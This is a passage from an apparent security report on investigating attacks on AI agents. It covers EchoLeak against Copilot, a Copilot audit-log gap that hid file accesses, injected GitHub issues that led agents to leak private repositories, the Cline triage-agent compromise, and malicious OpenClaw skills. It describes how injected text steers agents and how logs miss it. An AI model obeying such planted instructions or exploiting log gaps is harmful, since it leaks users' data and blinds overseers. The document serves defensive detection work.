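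The published accounts also classify the attack differently. Ravia proposes a new term, "LLM scope violation", for an untrusted message that gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia also lists three OWASP categories and thinks indirect prompt injection fits best. Reddy and Gujral assign the steps to at least five categories. They link the instruction not to mention the email to OWASP's category for logging and monitoring failures, and to US government controls on what audit records contain. In the published attack, that instruction hid the email from the employee. Because of a different fault in Copilot, a similar request could also keep a file access out of the audit log.

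### A summary with no file in the log

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found this fault by accident on 4 July 2025. He was trying to generate audit events to test a feature his company was developing, and noticed that some were incomplete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a simple way to reproduce the fault. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log named the file. When he also asked it not to provide a link, Copilot still gave the summary, but the log didn't name the file. This worked on any file, including ones he hadn't previously opened through Copilot.

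heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, in which Copilot recorded the conversation but not the document. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service, the audit log gets a file-access event under her name. When Copilot reads the file for her, the log gets only a Copilot interaction record. Korman thinks this is the right design, since she didn't open the file herself. But when the interaction record omitted the file, there was no file-access event to show that Copilot had read it.

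Korman reported the fault immediately. On 7 July, Microsoft's security response team marked the report as "reproducing", and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. His article appeared on 19 August. An investigator should treat records from before 18 August 2025 as possibly incomplete, even those made after the July change, because Microsoft didn't consider the repair finished until then.

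The fault was at least a year old, as Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, had discussed it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that Bargury said there that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Zenity Labs also lists a demonstration of Copilot reading sensitive content "without leaving a trace". Korman learned of Bargury's work only after making his own report. Attackers could have learned the method from Bargury's talk, although neither Korman nor heise online identifies anyone who used it maliciously.

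Customers learned about the fault from Korman and the press. Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to notify customers. It classified the fault as "important" rather than "critical", and said it wouldn't assign a CVE number because customers didn't need to do anything. EchoLeak had received a number even though its fix was also automatic, so the severity rating seems to be why this fault didn't get one. Korman accepts that Microsoft followed its policy but disagrees with the policy. He points out that some companies rely on these logs to meet legal duties, such as those under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

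Korman's objection is stronger than Microsoft's position because customers, though they had no software to update, had to decide whether to trust their old records. A flaw can have a CVE number even when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists a later flaw as CVE-2026-26129 and says that customers need take no action. Another Microsoft advisory with the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), covers CVE-2026-42824, a command injection flaw that Microsoft published on 4 June 2026. Flaws of EchoLeak's general type have continued to appear, and customers can at least track those that have numbers.

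### What an investigator would have got wrong

Suppose an employee resigned in June 2025 to join a competitor, and her employer wanted to know whether she had taken its customer list. An investigator searched the audit log for the list's file name and found no access by her account. The log showed that she had used Copilot several times in her last week, but no files were listed in those records. She could have asked Copilot for a summary of the list with no link to the file, then copied the answer, but the investigator would probably have concluded that she had asked general questions and never saw the list.

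The same mistake could have affected a company checking whether an attacker had used a stolen account. The company might have told a regulator that the intruder saw three files when Copilot had summarised thirty. An alert on a sensitive file's name would also have failed, because there was no name for the rule to match. A manager who saw no alerts on the dashboard might then have concluded that nobody had accessed the file.

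The right conclusion was that the log couldn't show whether the employee had read the customer list. In the grading system from the previous section, the claim that she read it would be "unsupported", which doesn't mean it was false. If the compliance copy of her conversation still existed, the investigator could have compared Copilot's answers with the contents of the list.

A customer checking whether EchoLeak was used against it between January and May 2025 could search AccessedResources for suspicious outside emails, but finding none would be weak evidence that it wasn't attacked. During those months, the field was unreliable when a user asked Copilot to leave out a link. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention its source, and this instruction may also have kept the email out of the audit record, though neither Ravia nor Korman reports testing this. The customer therefore has to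 rely mainly on Microsoft's statement that there were no attacks.

The August fix doesn't help with older records unless Microsoft also filled in the missing names, and neither Korman nor heise online reports that it did. A team with an open case from before the fix should note this limitation in its findings.

### What Copilot records now

Copilot's audit records are part of Audit (Standard), the basic logging service. According to Microsoft's documentation from early 2026, customers with auditing switched on get these records without further configuration. The next table compares the records with the ten fields from the previous section.

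| Field | What the Copilot audit record contains |
|---|---|
| Time | When the interaction took place |
| Identity | The user's account, plus the agent's identifier, name and version if one was involved |
| Session | A thread identifier |
| Prompt | An identifier and a flag for an attempted jailbreak, but no text |
| Retrieved documents | The name, location and sensitivity label of each resource, and a flag for detected injection, but no text |
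| Tool name | Plugins available in the interaction, including web search |
| Arguments | No documented field |
| Result | Whether access to each resource succeeded, and an identifier for the reply |
| Approval | No documented field |
| Parent step | No documented field |

Responders can use the record to find out who used Copilot, when, and with which files, but not what the user asked or what Copilot answered. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends leaving out this text because administrators could otherwise read employees' private questions, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect company secrets from the log. These are good reasons to restrict access to the text, but responders need a way to get it quickly.

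Microsoft documents two flags for attacks. JailbreakDetected applies to a prompt and indicates that the user tried to get around Copilot's restrictions. XPIADetected applies to a resource, such as an email or document, in which Microsoft detected an injection. An older version of Microsoft's page lists only JailbreakDetected, so customers investigating EchoLeak in 2025 may not have had XPIADetected.

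XPIADetected is a valuable addition because it identifies the exact resource to examine. A team can easily set its SIEM to alert whenever the flag is true. However, a false value means only that Microsoft's detection found nothing. The EchoLeak email got past the classifier, so the flag would presumably have been false for the message that caused the leak.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the record. The *Copilot interaction events overview*, which sets out the formal schema, has neither flag. It also includes a sample record from Word in which AccessedResources is empty, although the user had a document about elephants open. The document is listed under Contexts, a separate field for where the user was working, so a search of AccessedResources alone would miss it. An empty AccessedResources field therefore doesn't prove either that Copilot used no file or that logging failed.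 Teams should check records from their own systems before writing rules based on the documentation.

The text of a conversation is available in two other places. One is the compliance copy in the user's mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that some of these copies had a blank preview, although the raw record contained the conversation in an encoded section. The section was easy to decode, but an investigator who looked only at the preview could have thought Microsoft hadn't saved the conversation.

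The other is an export interface that lets an approved program collect conversations for the whole company. It requires an administrator's consent and a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Microsoft lists filters for conversations in Word, Excel, Teams and two forms of Copilot chat, and says the interface doesn't support others. Outlook isn't on the list, so a team that expects to investigate email attacks should test before an incident what it can export.

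The audit page doesn't give a retention period for Copilot's own records, so a team needs to check its audit retention settings. The page gives 180 days for records of AI applications from other companies, which customers pay for according to use. If the same period applied to Copilot's records, a record from the day Korman found the fault would have expired at the end of December 2025. Mailbox copies follow the company's own retention policies, which may set a shorter or longer period.

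Keeping these records longer can create a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side in a lawsuit could demand a file if a record shows that Copilot read it. Legal staff should therefore help decide how long to keep the records, and the decision should allow for attacks that nobody discovers for months.

### Testing the log with a marked file

Korman's discovery suggests a simple test for any assistant that reads company files. A tester creates a file with a distinctive phrase, asks the assistant about the file, and checks whether the file's name is in the audit log. If the phrase appears in the answer, the assistant must have used the file, so an audit record without its name is incomplete.

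Office 365 for IT Pros did a version of this after Microsoft's fix. The tester asked Copilot to find a recent document about the audit problem and summarise it without a link or reference. The audit record listed the files that Copilot had consulted. This is useful independent evidence that the fix worked, but it was one published test with one form of Copilot chat. A company can run a fuller version on its own systems:

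1. Create a harmless file and put in it an invented fact that exists nowhere else, such as "the Marlow depot has 47 green doors". Save its name, location and identifier.
2. Give a test account access to the file, and wait until Copilot can find it.
3. Ask for an ordinary summary, then for a summary without a link or reference. In a new conversation, ask how many green doors the depot has without mentioning the file.
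4. Note the exact time of each question and save the full answer.
5. Export every Copilot record for that account and period, and look for the file in both AccessedResources and Contexts.
6. Check that the same records have reached the SIEM with these fields intact.

The export in step 5 should be by account and time, because a search by file name would miss a record that lacks the name. Step 6 matters because a connector between Purview and the SIEM may drop or shorten fields even when Microsoft's own log is complete.

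The test passes if the answer includes the invented fact and the audit record names the file, and fails if the answer includes the fact but the record doesn't name the file. If neither the fact nor the file's name appears, Copilot probably didn't find the file, and the tester should try again. If the record names the file but the answer lacks the fact, Copilot may have read the file without using it, in which case the audit entry is still correct.

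A single failure proves that the log has a gap, but Copilot may handle the same question differently each time, so a few passes are weak evidence that the log is complete. Even if thirty independent runs all pass, the failure rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The tester should repeat each question and try each application that employees use, such as Word, Teams and Outlook. Microsoft can change Copilot without any action by the customer, as it did in July 2025, so earlier results may no longer apply. Monthly testing is a reasonable compromise for most companies.

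The team can also use the marked file to test detection. If no employee has a reason to use the file, the team can write a rule that raises an alert whenever its name appears in a Copilot record. The tester then measures how long the alert takes to reach an analyst. If the record is correct but no alert arrives, the problem is in the rule or the SIEM.

A similar test works for emails. The tester uses an outside account to send a harmless message containing an invented fact, asks Copilot about that fact, and checks that the Copilot record identifies the message. The identifier in that record may differ from the one in the mail log, so it is better to learn how to match them before an incident.

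### Which events would have raised an alert

For the 2025 cases, the answers below assume that a company had Microsoft's ordinary logs and typical rules for malware, failed logins and unfamiliar websites, but no rules specific to Copilot.

| Event | Log source | Closest technique | Would an alert have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EchoLeak email arrives | Mail log | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | No. It had no malicious attachment, and Microsoft's classifier missed it |
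| The employee asks Copilot a question | Copilot interaction record | None | No. This is normal use |
| Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | AccessedResources in the interaction record | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001); Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | No. A special rule could have found the combination, but with many false alarms |
| Copilot's answer includes an image address with company data | Compliance copy in the mailbox | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | No. A rule would have had to examine the text of answers |
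| The employee's device requests the image through Microsoft Teams | Company network log | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | No. The connection went to a familiar Microsoft address |
| The Teams service contacts the attacker's server | Microsoft's internal records | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Not for the customer, who couldn't see the connection |
| Copilot summarises a file but the log omits its name | Copilot interaction record | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085), if someone did this to steal data | No. Even a rule for that file would have had no name to match |

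## Coding agents on GitHub: issue text treated as instructions

GitHub is a website where software teams keep code in repositories, some public and some private. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. If a developer has a coding agent read the issues, a stranger can get text to that agent as easily as the EchoLeak attacker could get text to Copilot. EchoLeak had to send data out through Copilot's reply, but many coding agents can also change files, run commands and publish their work. An investigator therefore has more tool calls to examine and more systems to check them against.

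### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that company researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated in May 2025. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server, which gives an agent tools for reading and changing repositories. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game.

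The researchers, playing the attacker, opened an issue on the Pacman repository. In its opening, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained that the project's author deserved more recognition. They proposed to fix this by reading the README in all of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author.

The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude went through them, found the malicious issue and read the private repositories. It then opened a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) on the public Pacman repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, contained the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

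The attack didn't need a bug in the MCP server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked on the user's account, so the agent could open whatever the user could. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and a user who read those requests could have refused the ones for private repositories. But Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. For those users, an approval field in the trace would show only a standing permission.

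The researchers published the conversation and the resulting pull request, which are good evidence that the attack worked. They gave no success rate, and they were promoting their own scanner for such attacks.

### The agent's trace and GitHub's own logs

The demonstration used a personal account. According to GitHub's *Security log events*, personal accounts have a security log, which is separate from an organisation's audit log. For the table, we assume the same steps took place in a company with GitHub's enterprise service, and we use GitHub's current documentation.

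| Step | Agent's trace | GitHub's logs |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue | Nothing yet | No audit event, though the issue's page has its author and time |
| The user asks about open issues | The prompt | Nothing |
| The agent reads the malicious issue | The tool call and the issue's text | Nothing |
| The agent reads private repositories | The tool calls and the files' contents | The requests and the token used, if the company streams them |
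| The agent opens a public pull request | The tool call and the text it published | The account, token and address of the pull request, but not its text |

The trace column assumes that the agent software stores prompts and tool results.

The gaps in GitHub's column come from what GitHub chooses to log. *Audit log events for your organization* lists entries for deleting, pinning and transferring an issue, but none for creating or reading one. Agents read repositories through GitHub's API, its interface for other programs. GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) says that an enterprise can add API requests for private repositories to its audit stream, but that GitHub leaves out requests for public ones. If an issue in a public repository caused an agent to read private repositories, the stream would include those reads but have no record of the issue.

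A rule that alerts on cloned repositories might not help either. An older edition of GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* defines git.clone as the event for cloning a repository. An agent that fetches one README through the API hasn't cloned the repository, so git.clone probably wouldn't appear in the log.

With GitHub's logs alone, an investigator could grade the private reads and the pull request as observed, but would have no record of the injection until somebody read the public issues. The trace contains the instruction and the matching actions in order, so with it the investigator could also grade the injection as observed.

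A later demonstration left even less in the audit log. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how researchers at Noma Security attacked GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in which an AI agent responds automatically to events in a repository. The researchers posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. When an automated process assigned the issue to someone, the agent read a README from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording the request.

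In GitLost, no user typed a prompt or approved a tool call, so nobody was in a position to notice. The data leaked through an issue comment, and GitHub's list of audit events includes editing, deleting and pinning comments but not posting them. A company can partly fill this gap with webhooks, which are messages that GitHub sends to the company's server when something happens in a repository. Panther, which sells a SIEM, describes webhooks and audit logs as complementary because they have different triggers and fields.

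### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort and answer incoming issues. This agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows on temporary computers. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt.

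*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how this exposed Cline's releases. Security researcher Adnan Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the repository. In every attempt, an instruction in the issue title got the agent to install a package that ran his code. This is good evidence that a stranger could have run commands in Cline's triage workflow.

Khan worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and from attacks he had tried on other projects. The triage workflow and the nightly release workflow shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. An attacker who controlled the triage job could leave altered files there for the release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline. Those tokens worked for ordinary releases as well as nightly test versions. The maintainers' account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), matches this description. Khan doesn't report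 running the whole chain against Cline.

The timeline combines both accounts with Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, from the security company StepSecurity.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Maintainers add the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately. Neither this report nor three later attempts gets a substantive reply |
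| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the workflows and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. Khan passes this on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
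| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, of Cline's command-line program |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring flags the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated |

The unauthorised release appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The release was possible because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. The maintainers checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

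How the attacker stole the token is less certain than the fact that it was used. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. A newsletter, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, says more definitely that someone found Khan's test before he published and used it to take the credentials, but Cline hasn't confirmed this. This report grades the unauthorised release as observed and the prompt injection against Cline as inferred. Logs from the triage jobs could show whether the injection happened, because they should connect each issue to the commands the agent ran, but Rizwan doesn't cite any.

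The failed nightly jobs are the best clue. Khan had published a tool that demonstrates cache attacks, and the failures matched a side effect of that tool. He found the failures in Cline's public build logs, where they had been since 31 January, more than two weeks before the release. The jobs failed in a clean-up step that hardly ever fails, which distinguishes them from the common nightly build failures that a maintainer could easily ignore.

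### How people noticed the Cline release

StepSecurity's system compared version 2.3.0 with earlier releases, which GitHub Actions had published automatically. A user account published version 2.3.0, and the release lacked a provenance attestation, a signed statement linking a package to its source code and the job that built it. StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Endor Labs, another security company, also detected it, according to *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026).

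Cline published a clean version nearly eight hours later. Neither Rizwan nor Likhith says when the maintainers learned of the problem, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came before they knew. Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. Build servers and automated scanners also download packages, so this isn't a count of victims.

The release matched the previous version except for one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. OpenClaw has had malicious add-ons, but the copy installed here was the genuine program. Likhith warns that it could give an attacker a lasting foothold because it runs in the background with wide access. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because the installation didn't start that background service. Responders can check whether the service is running on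 each affected computer.

Later cases are mostly demonstrations. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers at Novee Security used issue text to attack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) covers two real campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, but both relied on stolen developer credentials, so Cline remains the more useful real case for this type of attack, even with its missing link.

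### A rule for three steps in one session

In both the GitHub MCP demonstration and GitLost, an agent reads text from an outsider, reads private data, and writes somewhere outsiders can see. These steps correspond to Willison's three ingredients, but they are actual events, so a rule can look for them in a trace.

```
for each session:
    outside_text  = empty list
    private_reads = empty list

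    for each successful event, in time order:
        if the event returned text an outsider could have written:
            add the event to outside_text

        if the event returned private data
           and outside_text is not empty:
            add the event to private_reads

        if the event wrote to a place outsiders can see
           and private_reads is not empty:
            raise an alert with outside_text, private_reads
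            and this event
```

The rule depends on who wrote each piece of text and whether each repository was public at the time. A SIEM can look up both and add them to the event. The lookup shouldn't rely on a repository's current visibility, because the owner may have made a private repository public since then.

In the GitHub MCP demonstration, reading the malicious issue adds an event to outside_text, and opening each README in a private repository adds one to private_reads. The rule raises an alert when the agent creates the pull request, but by then the salary is already public. To prevent the leak, the agent software would have to run the same test before each write and hold the call until someone approves it.

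Legitimate work can also set off the rule. Suppose a customer reports in a public issue that a company's free software library crashes when it contacts the company's server. A developer asks her agent to investigate. The agent reads the issue, looks at the server's code in a private repository and opens a pull request with a fix for the public library. These three steps occur in the same order as in the attack, so the rule raises an alert.

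An analyst can tell the cases apart by reading the prompt and the published text. The developer's request gives the agent a reason to look at the server's code, but a request to look at open issues doesn't explain why the agent would publish a salary. The fix should also contain no private information. A program could check whether the new text repeats passages from the private files, but an attacker can ask the agent to paraphrase or encode them, so a clean result isn't enough to close the alert. How many false alarms a team can tolerate depends on how often its developers do this kind of work.

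Invariant Labs proposes a stricter rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have stopped the agent at its first private read, before any data left. It would also have stopped the developer's agent from examining the server's code. The rule suits an agent that only answers issues, which seldom needs a second repository. For a developer's general assistant, holding the final write for approval is probably more practical.

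The three-step rule misses several attacks:

- If the agent reads private data before it reads the malicious text, the order is wrong, although the model still has the data and can leak it. Dropping the order of the two reads fixes this but produces more alerts.
- The Novee researchers found that instructions could persist between runs of an OpenAI workflow, where one agent could leave a malicious file for another. The two runs would have separate session identifiers. To catch this, the rule would have to treat any file written after reading outside text as outside text itself.
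- The attack that Khan describes needs no private repository and no public comment. The triage agent runs a command, and the theft happens later in a different workflow. For this, a team needs a separate rule for any shell command that an agent runs after reading an outsider's text.

### Joining agent traces to GitHub's records

To run the rule or investigate an alert, a team has to connect events from different systems. This is easiest with GitHub's own coding agent, GitHub Copilot. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, events from an agent session include an `agent_session_id`, an `actor_is_agent` field, and the name of the person who started the work. An analyst can take the session ID from a suspicious pull request and find the other audit events from that session.

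GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that each commit, or saved change, by its cloud agent includes a link to the session's log. The commit names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes an audit event for agent tasks, and *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026) describes new searches by repository, user and status. Once responders know which issue contained the attack, they can use these searches to find other sessions in the same repository.

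The audit log doesn't include the text of the conversation. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* notes that the log omits prompts that users send to Copilot on their own computers. Since July 2026, a public preview has let certain enterprise customers send prompts, replies and tool calls to a SIEM if an administrator switches it on (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026).

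These streamed records are harder to join than the audit events, because GitHub's list of their fields includes the user, the time and a GitHub request identifier, but not agent_session_id. Audit events also have a request identifier, but GitHub doesn't document whether the two match, so a team should test this on a harmless task. GitHub trims records larger than 1 MB and marks them as truncated, so the attacker's text may be missing from a marked record.

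Some of the records are available only briefly, which affects what responders should save first.

| Record | How far back a team can look | What connects it to other records |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of agent sessions | 24 hours | Agent, repository and user |
| Copilot prompts, replies and tool calls | 48 hours through the API, longer if the team streams them | User, time and request identifier |
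| Git events, such as clones | Seven days through the API | Account, repository and time |
| Audit log of agent activity | 180 days | Session identifier, user and token |
| Link in the agent's commit | As long as the commit exists | Address of the session log |

The seven-day figure comes from Plushcap's *Audit log streaming is now in public beta*, which summarizes an older GitHub announcement, so teams should check the figure against their own accounts.

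For an agent in GitHub Actions, an investigator can use the issue number to find the workflow run, whose log may contain the agent's commands. Levi gives the issue and run numbers for GitLost, so readers can follow the attack from the issue to the public comment. In the Cline attack, as Khan describes it, only a shared cache linked the triage run to the release run, so no identifier would have connected them. The attack forced old files out by filling the cache, which GitHub's audit log would not have recorded because it logs cache deletions only when someone makes them through the API. An investigator would have to compare cache names and times in the two build logs.

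Working backwards from releases is more reliable. Cline's maintainers matched each published version of their editor extension to a tag in the source code and to a workflow run. For npm, they compared the contents of each package with the source code. Version 2.3.0 would fail the first check because no workflow run had produced it. Checking only the publisher's name would have missed the attacker's release, which appeared under Cline's own account.

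### When the agent uses a person's account

Claude Desktop isn't part of GitHub Copilot, and in the demonstration it acted through the user's account. GitHub would probably have recorded the reads of private repositories and the pull request as the user's own actions, with no session identifier. An investigator might suspect the user of leaking the data on purpose.

GitHub's event for a new pull request has fields for the token, the type of access and the program that made the request, which may help distinguish the agent's activity from the developer's. If the agent has a token that nothing else uses, an analyst can filter for it. Filtering doesn't separate two sessions that share the token, so the agent software should store the time of every call and the address of every pull request it creates. Giving the agent its own account is better still, because responders can then restrict the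 agent to chosen repositories and shut it off without locking out a developer.

### Containment on GitHub

Before changing anything, responders should save the malicious issue, the trace and the build logs, because the attacker can edit the issue. They can then revoke the agent's token, which cuts off its access to every repository at once. If the agent used a person's token, that person's other tools may stop working.

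Closing a malicious pull request leaves its contents visible. The team should remove the published text and any branch that contains it, and assume that someone has already copied the data. If the private files contained passwords or keys, the owners need to replace them, even if the pull request was public for only a few minutes.

The order of steps matters more for an agent in GitHub Actions. The team should disable the triage workflow, cancel its running jobs and stop the release workflows. It should then delete the shared caches and remove caching from any workflow that handles publishing credentials, as Cline did. The team should replace secrets only after that, since an altered cache could otherwise give the attacker the new ones at the next nightly run. It has to replace every secret that a connected workflow could reach, even if the triage workflow had no access to it. Cline's triage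 workflow had no publishing tokens.

Responders also have to prove that the old secrets no longer work. They can make a harmless request with the old token before revoking it, then repeat the request afterward and confirm that the service refuses it. Cline now requires testing the credential itself instead of relying on a management page. The anonymous message of 10 February claimed that the credentials still worked, and Cline could also have repeated the check in response.

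Cline responded to the bad package by publishing a clean version and then deprecating version 2.3.0. Deprecation on npm displays a warning but doesn't prevent installation, so removing the version is more effective where npm's rules allow it. A public advisory helps other companies search for affected computers. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) gives its publication date as 19 February, two days after the release, so scanners that rely on this database may have been unable to detect the bad version until then. Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw, so users had to remove it separately.

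Maintainers who publish through automated workflows should also disable their older publishing tokens. Plate makes this point about Cline, where an old token let the attacker bypass the automated process. Rizwan compares the original triage agent's setup to giving every GitHub user a shell, and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

### Which events would have raised an alert

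The rows on the GitHub MCP demonstration assume a company with ordinary logs and no rules for agents. The Cline rows list what the published accounts establish.

| Event | Log source | Closest technique | Would an alert have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP demonstration: the attacker opens an issue containing instructions | The issue's page | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | No. GitHub has no audit event for a new issue |
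| MCP demonstration: the agent reads the issue | Agent trace | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | No. The user had asked the agent to read issues |
| MCP demonstration: the agent reads private repositories | Agent trace; GitHub's API stream, if switched on | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | No. The account had permission |
| MCP demonstration: the agent opens a public pull request | Agent trace; GitHub audit log | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | No. The three-step rule would have fired here |
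| Cline: an issue title gets the triage agent to run a command (shown only in Khan's copy) | Workflow run log | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001); AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Unknown. Nobody has published evidence of this step in Cline's own repository |
| Cline: nightly release jobs fail unusually | Build logs | Too little evidence to choose one | No known alert. Khan found the failures by reading the logs |
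| Cline: someone publishes version 2.3.0 with an exposed token | npm registry | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000); in ATT&CK, Compromise Software Supply Chain (T1195.002) | Yes, at StepSecurity after 14 minutes |
| Cline: the package installs OpenClaw | Software records on the user's computer | Compromise Software Supply Chain (T1195.002) | Probably not from malware rules, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program |

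## OpenClaw: malicious add-ons and exposed control panels

The Cline attacker put OpenClaw on other people's computers, but many people install it on purpose. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released the agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it later became Moltbot and then OpenClaw. It runs on the user's machine, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can manage a calendar, browse the web and run system commands. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it can also act without a prompt.

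A background program called the gateway connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. The user can manage it through a web-based control panel. Add-ons, called skills, are short instruction files for the agent, sometimes with scripts. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish one on the project's registry, ClawHub (formerly ClawdHub). OpenClaw also keeps text files on disk, including its memory, and loads them into later conversations.

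### Work credentials on a personal machine

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* says the agent needs the user's files, passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies to work as designed. If an employee connects it to the company's Slack, a Slack token is saved on her computer. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, found that OpenClaw stored such tokens in a plain text file. A thief who copies the file can use the token from anywhere, and Slack may record the activity under the employee's name.

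The employer may not know that the agent exists. Microsoft and GitHub keep central records of their agents, but most evidence about OpenClaw is on the machine where it runs. On 28 January 2026, SOC Prime, which publishes detection rules, released one that finds installation attempts in web proxy logs. OpenClaw also announces its gateway on the local network, so a team can listen for those announcements in the office. Neither method finds a copy on an employee's home computer, so the employer also has to look for unfamiliar apps and tokens in Slack, its mail system and its other services.

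### MITRE's four cases

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw covering four cases from the previous two weeks. All four were findings or demonstrations by researchers, although MITRE calls them "critical incidents". The table combines the investigation's summaries with the step-by-step records in ATLAS.

| Case | How it starts | Malicious or unauthorised prompt? | Configuration change? | Command run? |
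|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels (AML.CS0048) | A researcher finds panels on the public internet | Yes, typed into the chat | No | Yes |
| Poisoned skill (AML.CS0049) | A user installs a skill with hidden instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-click link (AML.CS0050) | A user clicks a link to a malicious site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control through a web page (AML.CS0051) | A user asks for a summary of a malicious page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

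The control-panel case is the closest to a real attack. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's record, labels it an Exercise and names Jamieson O'Reilly as the researcher. He found hundreds of live panels, and a proxy fault let him enter some that had a login. In the configuration file, he read keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram and Slack. This is good evidence that real users had exposed their credentials, but not that criminals took them.

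The investigation says it led to seven new techniques but doesn't identify them. Six entries in ATLAS have the date 30 January 2026:

- Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002)
- Malicious Link (AML.T0011.003)
- Escape to Host (AML.T0105), which means breaking out of a restricted environment
- Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106)
- Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107)
- AI Agent (AML.T0108), which means using the victim's agent to receive and carry out an attacker's commands

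The missing one may be AML.T0104, a number that no longer appears in the catalogue. MITRE overstates when it calls the seven "unique to OpenClaw". Malicious links and escapes from restricted environments are old techniques with counterparts in ATT&CK, and only the two agent entries describe something new.

### The common steps as places to detect

MITRE found that prompt injection, tool invocation and configuration changes recurred across the four cases. In the ATLAS records, prompt injection and tool invocation each appear in three cases, and configuration changes appear in two. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such recurring steps chokepoints, because a defender who watches them can catch several attacks.

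A better candidate is the start of a process, when the computer begins running a command or program. This happened in all four cases, but the pattern is hard to see in the catalogue because MITRE uses AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) for three of them and Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) for the one-click link. Endpoint monitoring software, which runs on each computer, can record the command and the program that started it without needing the text of any prompt.

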